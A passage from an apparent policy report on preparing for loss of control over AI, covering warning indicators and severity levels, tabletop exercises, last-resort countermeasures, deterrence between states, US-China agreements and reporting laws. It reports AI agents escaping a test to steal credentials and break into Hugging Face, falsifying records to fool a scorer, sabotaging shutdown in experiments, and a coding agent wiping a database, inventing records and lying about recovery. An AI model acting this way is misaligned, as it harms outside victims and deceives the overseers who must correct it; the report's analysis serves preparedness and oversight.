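| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions or help beyond its limits | Unexpected network connections |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations | An agent trained to collect coins ran past them, because in training they had always been at the far right |
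| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less safe after release | User ratings reward persuasive answers over true ones |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven have already appeared, but they assign none of their cases to unauthorised resource acquisition. The Hugging Face break-in five months later was a clear case of it.

Most of these signs are weaker evidence than the blood supplies. Several come from experiments designed to provoke the behaviour, and clearer instructions made some models less likely to sabotage the shutdown mechanism. Cold War analysts could also study how earlier wars had begun, but nobody has seen a large-scale loss of control or knows which of the seven signs would come before one.

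False alarms are another problem. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents a week, of which ten attempt a serious break-in. Its monitor flags nine of the ten, but also 1% of the harmless agents, or about 1,000.

0.01 × 99,990 = about 1,000 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real, and tired staff would soon start dismissing the alarms. If the company waited for a second sign that was equally accurate and independent of the first, it would catch about eight of the ten break-ins with about ten false alarms, so almost half the alarms would be real. Two signs are therefore much stronger evidence than one, though the advantage shrinks if the same harmless behaviour tends to trigger both.

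OpenAI's staff treated the warning signs of May and June as separate technical problems, whereas an analyst trained in warning would have asked what the signs meant together.

### The Hugging Face break-in on a scale from 0 to 5

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose six warning levels. They did not say which level the world had reached in February 2026, and the break-in happened after they published.

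| Level | Main criteria | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere | No |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests | The agents were in a test, but their victim was not |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that agree on one indicator | It was more serious than this |
| 3, high | Similar incidents across different uses, two or more indicators together, or growing sophistication | Yes |
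| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; and/or autonomous operation that undermines safety mechanisms | Yes, under the last criterion |
| 5, emergency | Control has broken down, correction fails and there is harm at scale; and/or misaligned autonomous operation has cascading effects | Probably not |

Level 4 fits best. The agents operated far outside their intended limits and broke through the isolation meant to contain them, which satisfies the last criterion for that level without any of the others. Stealing credentials was unauthorised resource acquisition, and organising other agents to get past security controls counts as manipulation under the definition above. Deception is arguable as a third indicator because it means misleading people, and the agents that falsified records did so mostly in small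 trials, to mislead an automated scorer. The third indicator could instead be goal misgeneralisation, since agents pursued a passing mark by forbidden means.

The case for level 5 is weaker. The agents pursued misaligned objectives across connected systems, first at Hugging Face and then at OpenAI. But Hugging Face locked them out, OpenAI shut down its runs, and no essential service failed.

An analyst who classified the same facts by where the model was running would instead choose level 1, because OpenAI was still testing the model and had not released it. The scale has no clear level for a test that harms outsiders, probably because its designers assumed that tests would stay contained.

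The list of criteria for level 4 is also ambiguous. If an incident has to meet all of the first four, the break-in does not qualify, since there had been no widespread incidents in real use. If any one is enough, much smaller events qualify. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the case of the coding agent that wiped a company's database as isolated and quickly contained, but they see deception, self-preservation and scheming in it. The agent invented more than 4,000 user records to hide the loss and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. With three indicators, concealment and measurable harm, the case would also reach level 4.

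Part of the problem is that the scale measures two things. "Widespread" describes the state of the world, as Britain's terrorism threat level does, while "three or more indicators in a single case" describes one event. The levels have the same names and colours as those in the US government's Cyber Incident Severity Schema, which rates individual incidents by their likely effect on public safety, the economy and national security. The break-in would probably rank as low or medium on that schema. Officials could use both ratings, since a system's behaviour may be alarming even when it has done little damage, but they would need to say which one they meant.

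Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also acknowledge that future systems may fail in ways nobody has listed, that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and that AI may act too fast for people to respond. They do not assign an action to each level, so an official who declared level 4 would still have to decide what to do.

Several people have called the break-in a "warning shot". In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* about the framework, one of its developers explains that soldiers and police use the phrase for a last attempt to prevent escalation. A person who fires a warning shot means to send a message, but OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, so people have to work out what the incident implies.

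### Who detects, who escalates and who contains

In July 2025 Somani and colleagues set out how developers and governments should prepare for a loss of control. They divide the work into three stages.

| Stage | AI developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Work with researchers on better tests for warning signs | Agree on a definition and criteria with developers, share information and track computing resources |
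| Escalation | Write procedures for raising the alarm and practise them | Consider compulsory reporting, and give employees safe ways to disclose risks |
| Containment | Prepare fast and flexible ways to contain a system, and show in advance why it is safe | Help protect model weights from theft, and improve safety governance |

National AI safety institutes would help industries and countries coordinate, and outside researchers would work on safety and containment. Somani and colleagues consider ordinary cybersecurity essential but possibly insufficient. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Models that anyone can download are even harder to contain, because people can change and run them without the developer's knowledge.

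They also found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The warning scale published seven months later offers possible thresholds, but someone still has to decide what response each one should trigger.

At most stages, the plan relies on the developer to act first, which makes sense because the developer has the logs and can stop its own system. But OpenAI did not notice its agents' role until nine days after the attack began, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. Victims therefore need a way to reach developers quickly, even before they know whose system is attacking them.

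*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed that the US government be able to detect AI emergencies for itself. The paper examines how the government would cope with a loss of control, the theft of a powerful model, and the use of a public model to make biological weapons. In the loss-of-control scenario, a company uses AI to speed up its own research tenfold. The AI designs many of the safeguards meant to contain it, and managers refuse to slow down because they fear a less careful competitor. Some employees want to alert the government but do not know whom to contact.

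Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with staff at leading AI developers, a hotline staffed by people trained in AI emergencies, and government auditors based inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. They also recommend a federal AI emergency unit, regular drills, and plans with agreed triggers. They note that AI was missing from the National Preparedness Report, a federal review of how ready the country is for disasters.

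An inspector might have made a difference at OpenAI in June, when on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The inspector would have seen the same alert but had less reason to keep the test on schedule. However, an inspector can also misread an alarm or get used to false ones.

Wasil and colleagues propose that, once the government detects a dangerous acceleration in AI research, it halt development, secure the model's weights and assemble experts within 48 hours. The timetable depends on the system still being on its developer's computers. Somani and colleagues pay more attention to cases where the system has left those computers, and a government would need both approaches.

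### A cyberattack with 26 dead

Smith and colleagues used their Robot Insurgency exercise to test how senior officials might respond. They ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and each run lasted two hours. Participants played the National Security Council's principals, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

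The participants first heard about a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible, and the participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected culprit | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
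| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| AI system that nobody controls | Lock down networks quickly across borders | Essential partner |

These responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to help secure the world's networks. Participants also said that the possibility of further attacks would push them to act more aggressively. They would therefore feel the most pressure to act when they knew least about who was attacking.

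Participants identified some steps worth taking no matter who was responsible. The government could strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But participants doubted that it could carry out a large shutdown. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable, and any shutdown would need the cooperation of the companies, some of them abroad, that made or ran the machines.

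The second half of the exercise was set a week later. Participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack by themselves, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

In every run, participants now wanted international cooperation, including with China, and wished that the two governments had already set up a private channel for such a crisis. They also wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. They asked for experts who could work out the AI system's goals, for rules of engagement against it, and for backups of finance, food and health systems. In one run, participants noted that they might not be able to trust the telephones and networks they needed to organise the response.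 In two runs, participants discussed what to ask of the public. Some suggested that people destroy dangerous machines themselves, but others feared that the public would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

Many participants in RAND's exercise thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by that point in the scenario. This partly reflects the exercise's design, in which the agents had already spread around the world. Smith and colleagues do not report how many participants favoured each option, and the exercise gives no evidence about how likely such an attack is.

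The exercise also took participants straight from not knowing who was responsible to being told that it was AI. This skipped what may be the hardest moment in a real crisis, when some officials would suspect an AI system, others would still blame China, and the president might have to decide before they agreed.

### Why attribution comes first

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an attack. If officials attribute an attack to a state when no state was behind it, retaliation could start a war that nobody intended. If they were 80% sure that China was responsible, retaliation would carry a one-in-five chance of punishing an innocent country and antagonising a government whose help they might need to stop the real culprit.

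Participants in the exercise wanted to know who owned the agents and whether the attack was deliberate. Investigators would first have to establish which computers launched the attack, then which AI model was running on them, who had started it and what that person had asked it to do. If an American company's model ran on stolen servers in Brazil after a user in France gave it a harmless task, tracing the attack to Brazil would reveal almost nothing about who was to blame.

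Investigators often identify hackers by their tools, working hours and choice of targets, but these clues may also mislead when the hacker is an AI agent. AI agents can use anyone's tools, work around the clock and choose targets for reasons a spy would not think of. An agent that broke into a health ministry to find the answers to a test would look much like a foreign intelligence service looking for medical records.

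AI developers may have better evidence than any intelligence agency. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found three break-ins it had not known about. In a crisis, a government could ask every major developer to do the same at once. The request would take little effort and would make sense whoever turned out to be responsible. These searches would not find a stolen or downloaded model, and a company might hesitate to admit fault, so investigators would still need evidence from the victims' networks.

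A government that carried out an attack could also blame it on an AI system that had supposedly escaped. Officials should therefore demand positive evidence of an accident, such as logs that show the agent's original task, rather than infer one from the lack of an obvious motive.

### Options of last resort

The participants discussed electromagnetic pulse weapons, which raises the question of what a government could do if an AI system had already spread everywhere. Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme measures in a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He chose them because they might work worldwide and the United States could conceivably use them alone and at short notice. He considered only an AI system that threatened an imminent catastrophe.

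| Option | Purpose | Likely cost | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Disable the electronics the AI system needs | Severe damage to power and other infrastructure, and a risk of nuclear war | Buildings and modern equipment might protect much of the hardware |
| Shutting down the global internet | Slow the system's spread and coordination | Severe disruption to essential services | The internet is spread across the world and has many backup routes |
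| Releasing specialised AI to hunt the system | Attack it more precisely | The hunter could cause unintended harm or escape control itself | Nobody knows whether it would work against a sophisticated opponent |

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. A nuclear pulse would be especially hard to justify. Other nuclear powers could mistake it for a first strike, and it would make sense only if it damaged the AI system more than people's ability to fight back. If the system had robots or backups that were protected from the pulse, people might destroy the computers and power grids they needed for their own defence. He argues that governments should coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most because good remedies are lacking.

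He deliberately left out local measures such as isolating networks or cutting the power to data centres. These measures are much better suited to incidents like those of 2026, in which every agent depended on computers that a known organisation could stop.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. In the first case, responders should try to contain and neutralise the system. In the second, only resilience built beforehand would help, by limiting what the system could attack. Responders might not know during a crisis which kind they faced, so they would have reason to try containment first and hold back the most destructive measures until they had good evidence that containment could not work.

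### Who would be in charge

In the United States, a 2016 presidential directive divided the response to a major cyberattack among several agencies. The FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security helps victims protect their systems, and the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence support. The Federal Emergency Management Agency coordinates disaster relief. This arrangement works reasonably well when the attacker is a person and the damage stays within familiar limits.

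Responding to a loss of control over an AI system would involve tasks that do not clearly belong to any existing agency. Somebody would have to tell a developer to stop its agents, preserve their records and check whether copies were running elsewhere. Participants in Robot Insurgency noted that the government has limited access to information about an AI system's behaviour and would depend on the companies that own the affected networks. Most people who understand such systems work in the private sector.

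Wasil and colleagues want the government to decide in advance which agency does what. Their proposed emergency unit would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. But coordinating departments is different from commanding them. If the FBI wanted to keep an AI agent running to trace its accomplices, and Homeland Security wanted to cut it off to protect a hospital, somebody would need the authority to choose between them.

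Responsibility should shift as the incident grows. The developer should stop its system at once and report what happened. If the system had reached other organisations, a cyber agency would take over. If people were dying or services were failing, emergency managers would lead the relief work. Any action against another country would need the president's approval. Each handover needs a written trigger and a named official, because agencies can lose hours arguing over whether an incident is serious enough to pass on.

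The official who can order a shutdown also needs to know what harm it would do. Cutting off a data centre might stop an agent but also disable a hospital's records, and in a passive loss of control the shutdown itself might be the disaster. Participants in the exercise wanted estimates of such side effects, which nobody could produce in the middle of an emergency.

### Whether a special plan would duplicate existing ones

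Critics can object that governments already have plans for cyberattacks, blackouts and epidemics, and that another plan would add meetings and confuse responders. The Hugging Face case is good evidence for this objection, because the company locked out the agents before it knew whose they were and without needing a theory of AI motives. The all-hazards principle extends the same reasoning to emergency services.

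General preparation may also be the better investment if most AI incidents are modest. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects frequent accidents that fall well short of a national catastrophe but add up to large losses. To reduce these losses, he proposes building resilience at every level, from individuals and companies to the national government, using lessons from civil defence and the preparations made for terrorism after 2001. He argues that this would also help a country compete, because one that gained $100 billion a year from AI but lost $50 billion to accidents would be worse off than one that gained $80 billion and lost $10 billion.

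RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* points out that policymakers have often been able to foresee the forces behind a crisis but have failed to plan for its most difficult forms. Existing plans do not cover how officials should check whether a human is behind an attack, when they should contact developers, or what they should tell a foreign government that might be under suspicion. A cyber team might also wipe an infected server and destroy notes that would show what the AI agents were planning.

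These gaps justify a short addition to the existing plans, like the special instructions for radiation, but do not require a separate emergency service. China already combines general emergency plans with AI-specific guidance to some extent. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters and has also issued a specific guide to emergencies involving generative AI services.

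Agencies could test whether such an addition was enough by running the Robot Insurgency exercise, which takes two hours and requires no preparation from participants. One group could use the current plans and another the plans with the addition, with the announcement that AI was responsible left out for both. If both groups took equally long to contact the developers and made the same mistakes about China, the critics would have a strong case.

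## Deterrence and agreements between states

If an AI agent escaped in one country and began breaking into hospitals and power companies, countries that had never built such a system would be in danger too. One state's failure to control its AI is therefore a security concern for its rivals. Governments have faced this problem before with industrial accidents. When the Chernobyl disaster spread radioactive material across Europe in April 1986, they could see the need for early warning without regarding the Soviet Union as an attacker. Five months later they adopted a convention that obliges a state to warn others of a nuclear accident that might affect them.

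Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state is in mortal danger if its rival builds a vastly more powerful AI system, whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival loses control, everyone is at risk, and if it keeps control, it can impose its will on everyone else. A government could therefore want to stop the project without knowing which outcome was more likely.

This reasoning applies mainly to active loss of control. If a country depends on AI systems too heavily to switch them off, it mostly endangers its own citizens, unless those systems run its air defences or missile warning. Sabotage would not help, because shutting the systems down could itself be disastrous.

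### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues call their form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They modelled it on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect its rivals to wreck the project first. They could do so in increasingly severe ways:

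| Stage | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages and get into their devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steal model weights, degrade training or make chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Delete code or disable a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Strike a data centre or its power station |
| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

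Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state can expect to lose its AI project if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. Their main concern is a bid for complete dominance and the automated AI research that might make it possible. They want states to spare data centres that only run services for consumers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because data centres are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. A developer could bury one deep underground, but construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal employees could still sabotage it.

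Hendrycks and colleagues set several conditions for keeping the standoff stable. Each side must know the stages of escalation and that the other is willing to escalate. States need cyberweapons good enough that they do not have to resort to missiles, and should build large data centres far from cities in case a rival uses missiles anyway. They should keep advanced chips from rogue actors and use inspections to help distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. Rivals should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that both remained vulnerable.

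Two of the methods could be counterproductive. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in the unpredictability of AI training, because the victim may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. But a developer who makes that mistake will try again, without learning that a rival is willing to act. Tampering with a model's weights or training data might also damage its safeguards and so make a loss of control more likely.

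### Red lines that are hard to see

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that MAD worked partly because a nuclear attack was a clear red line, and the victim could very probably retaliate with devastating effect. Under MAIM, a state would have to act before its rival had harmed anyone, based on a judgement of where the rival's research might lead. In that respect, MAIM is closer to Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor than to MAD.

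Even a red line that sounds precise, such as fully automated AI research, would leave room for argument. If AI systems did 60% of a laboratory's research one year and 90% the next, its government could say that people were still in charge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, makes a similar criticism in *Refining MAIM*. It agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about states' strategic position, but finds MAIM's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. It also questions whether threats of sabotage are credible.

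A threat is less credible if carrying it out could start a war. A threat to bomb a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia is hard to believe, because the United States and China have nuclear weapons. A threat of a cyberattack is more believable, but the attack might delay the project by only a few weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and that if both sides understand the stages of escalation, neither will mistake a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. That understanding would help, but in a crisis the victim would still have to guess how far the attacker meant to go.

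Rivals also have to notice the danger in time. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues admit in their proposal for MAIM. Their proposal relies on spying, and they say an undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or Slack would be enough to spy on most companies. They add that states could demand inspections by threatening sabotage. But if automated research ran at ten times today's pace, a month-old intelligence report would miss as much progress as is now made in ten months.

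MAIM is also easier to enforce while AI projects need huge data centres, which satellites can find. If a developer could spread a project across dozens of ordinary sites, an attacker would have more targets and be less sure of having hit the right ones. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI development may eventually need less computing power or less centralisation. They suggest that AI systems could then inspect projects on site and, to protect the developer's secrets, report only whether it had kept to the agreed limits. They call the idea speculative. It would also require both governments to trust the AI inspector.

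*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), published after six months of criticism, argues from the premise that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. It concludes that states will be inclined to sabotage each other with or without MAIM, and that MAIM could make the situation more stable. *Superintelligence Strategy* had already rejected two alternatives. It argued that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities and nobody could check who had stopped, and that a government project to win outright would provoke attacks.

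Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that rivals would do nothing, but it does not make the red lines clearer or the research easier to observe. They may be right about what states will want to do, but a strong temptation to attack could lead to war as easily as to restraint.

### How much risk a racing state would accept

Officials who think falling behind China is the greater danger are weighing the risk of losing to a rival against the risk of losing control of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that governments in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

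Suppose losing control would do a state 100 units of harm and losing to its rival would do 40. If the state holds back, it has a 50% chance of losing to the rival. If it races, it will not lose to the rival but may lose control.

Expected harm from holding back = 0.5 × 40 = 20

Expected harm from racing = risk of losing control × 100

A state that weighs only these two dangers will race as long as the risk of losing control is below 20%.

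According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere, so Robert Oppenheimer asked Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable. Compton reportedly set the limit at three in a million. Calculations suggested that the real risk was below that, and the test went ahead. The 20% in the example is about 67,000 times Compton's limit.

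Hendrycks and colleagues place this exchange after the defeat of Nazi Germany, when the Americans no longer had a rival to beat. But in his memoirs Compton dates the fear to 1942, when he believed Germany might build the bomb first. He wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Officials who used his limit in the example would have to treat losing control as about 170,000 times as bad as losing to the rival. If losing control meant human extinction, they would be treating defeat as no worse than 48,000 deaths.

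Less extreme changes also lower the risk that a state will accept:

| Change to the example | Highest risk of losing control the state accepts |
|---|---|
| No change | 20% |
| A state that races still has a 30% chance of losing to its rival if it keeps control | About 9% |
| Losing to the rival does 10 units of harm instead of 40 | 5% |
| A state that holds back has a 5% chance of losing instead of 50% | 2% |

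Diplomats have the most influence over how much a government gives up by holding back on AI development. If each government can check that the other is also holding back, neither gives up much.

The calculation also leaves out what happens when both sides race. If each takes an independent 20% risk, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. If only one holds back, the other's 20% risk remains, so each still has the same reason to race. Countries outside the race face the same danger with no prospect of winning.

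Sabotage can change the result only if it harms the victim beyond stopping its project. Otherwise, a state whose project failed early would be no worse off than if it had held back, so it might as well race. Suppose sabotage succeeds 80% of the time, before the system becomes dangerous, and ruins expensive equipment, which adds 5 units of harm to the 20 the state would suffer by holding back. The expected harm from racing is then at least 0.8 × (20 + 5) = 20, even with no risk of losing control, so racing is no better than holding back.

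All of this depends on how high officials believe the risk is. If the true risk were 30% but officials believed scientists who told them it was 15%, they would race.

### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese leaders first discussed an emergency channel for AI at a 2023 summit in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when delegations met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials "naturally" see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability.

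In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The narrower commitment would still allow a president to launch missiles after a warning that only software had examined.

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. According to the Los Angeles Times, that changed in spring 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Before Xi's September visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about AI risks. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that the risks included uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state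 groups. Officials thus listed uncontrolled AI alongside human attackers, although this is not a formal classification.

On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed both in almost the same words but used the term "AI" instead of "super intelligence", which is Trump's name for AI in general (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House did not say who would run the channel or which incidents would require its use.

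In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that the two governments could use the channel whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the incident would qualify under Triolo's suggestion but might not cause enough harm to be among the cases Chan expects the governments to focus on.

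Bessent said in November that he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Chinese officials had treated that concern as academic two years earlier.

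Bessent then announced an understanding about military AI but described it in two ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the first version would rule out missile defences that fire before a person can react. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

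Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that when an interviewer asked what the guardrails would involve, he said he and Xi had not gone into definitions.

| Understanding | What the two sides accepted | What each can verify |
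|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use them | Public statements, but not how the other's command system works |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | Talks on risks and benefits, with another round due in November | Whether meetings take place |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | A direct line for AI incidents | Whether the other side answers, but not whether it reports everything |
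| Military AI, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions, in Bessent's account | Almost nothing without an agreed text |
| Joint guardrails, November 2026 | To develop some, in Trump's account | Nothing yet |

Goldstein sees a shared interest in preventing "AI anarchy" as the one thing that might bring the two countries together, as fear of nuclear war did for the United States and the Soviet Union. He also warns that the difficulties of monitoring and verification may be impossible to overcome. Cold War satellites could count missile silos, but no satellite could detect a programmer removing the step in which an officer approves a strike. Chip tracking would show where a country's computing power is, but not what its armed forces do with it.

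The incident channel is easier to test. If Washington warned Beijing that an American company's agent had entered a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese investigators could look for it there. A lack of warnings would prove much less. OpenAI took nine days to notice that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face, and the US government could not have reported an attack that the company did not know about. Triolo therefore says that both governments must first require their companies to report serious incidents. He thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are bad, but its survival would depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. To convince Beijing that a break-in was an accident, Washington might have to hand over logs that also revealed what an American model could do.

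## What governments have adopted so far

Most governments that have discussed loss of control have only named it as a risk. An incident channel between governments does little good unless someone is required to report an escaped AI system and someone has the legal power to stop it.

| Document | Date and status | Does it name loss of control? | Harm threshold | Who must do what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
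| EU Code of Practice | July 2025, voluntary but tied to a binding law | Yes, as a systemic risk | No figure | Developers assess the risk and report serious incidents |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025, guidance | Yes | None | Advises developers and users |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | September 2025, not passed | Yes | None | Developers would submit models for evaluation before release |
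| MI5 threat update | October 2025, speech | Yes, in other words | None | Nobody |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Any death or injury for a report; over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, for a "catastrophic risk" | Developers report to the state's emergency office |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026, not passed | Yes | 10 deaths or $100 million for one of several triggers | Developers would keep a means of shutdown, and Homeland Security could order them to use it |
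| Australia's 18 recommendations | November 2026, accepted but not yet law | As "misaligned behaviour" | None | Government considers compulsory reports and a new criminal offence |

### Naming the risk

Most of the threats that MI5 head McCallum described in his annual update on 16 October 2025 came from people. He reported near-record numbers of terrorism investigations and fast-rising threats from states (McCallum, 2025, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*). He also said that terrorists use AI for propaganda and to scout targets, while states use it to manipulate elections and improve cyberattacks (Insurance Journal, 2025).

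In The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI*, he distinguishes this from AI systems that might escape human control, contrasting "today's threats" with "potential future risks" from autonomous systems. He thus treats AI as a risk for MI5 to consider, but not as an adversary.

MI5 was able to take up loss of control over AI under existing law. The Security Service Act 1989 makes it responsible for protecting national security, "in particular" against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, foreign agents and attempts to overthrow parliamentary democracy. People carry out all of these threats, but the words "in particular" allow MI5's role to cover other dangers too.

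The speech prompted Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, to ask what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. The House of Lords scheduled a short debate on his question, with no vote, for 8 January 2026. According to the House of Lords Library's briefing, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had recently said that many experts took loss of control seriously and that it warranted close attention.

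Britain does most of its technical work on loss of control at the AI Security Institute. The government launched the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025 to reflect a focus on risks with security implications. One of its teams designs and tests ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, such as having people audit behaviour that a monitor has flagged. Another team funds alignment research.

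The January 2025 edition of the National Risk Register, Britain's public list of emergencies to prepare for, had no separate entry for loss of control over AI. The register covers sudden events, and the government analyses AI separately as a long-term or "chronic" risk. That approach suits passive loss of control, but not a sudden attack by an AI agent on hospital computer systems.

In October 2023, US President Biden issued an executive order covering AI models that might evade human control through deception, as well as models that might help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Developers of such models had to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

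A 2022 US law required the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risks, including those that involve no hostile actor. RAND prepared the assessment and published it in 2024. It covers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid and comet strikes, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change. The law also required the department to write a strategy for protecting civilians in such a catastrophe and to test it in an exercise.

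American intelligence agencies focus more on rivals. In March 2026, Director of National Intelligence Gabbard presented that year's Annual Threat Assessment to the Senate (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, says it treats AI as a main component of national power and China as the most prominent competitor. On that view, the danger is that another state will get ahead.

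Defence legislation focuses more on control. The 2025 defence act made it national policy that AI must not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 act required the Pentagon to set up a committee on future AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks). The committee is to report to Congress in early 2027 on how the armed forces should adopt and govern such systems.

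The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so officials do not have to choose between the two labels. The framework in the table, from bodies under China's internet regulator, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. China's national emergency plan also covers AI security incidents.

Australian officials have used several labels since OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. The prime minister's department's *Terms of Reference* for the official review describe its subject as an "AI-driven cyber incident". The Australian Cyber Security Centre's alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, uses the language of AI researchers. But when the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that runs the centre, warned of an "unprecedented" AI threat in October 2026, it was mainly concerned with hackers and foreign governments using AI,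 according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026).

### Requiring reports

California's SB 53 is the clearest example of a law that names loss of control and requires companies to report it. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

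A critical safety incident is any of these:

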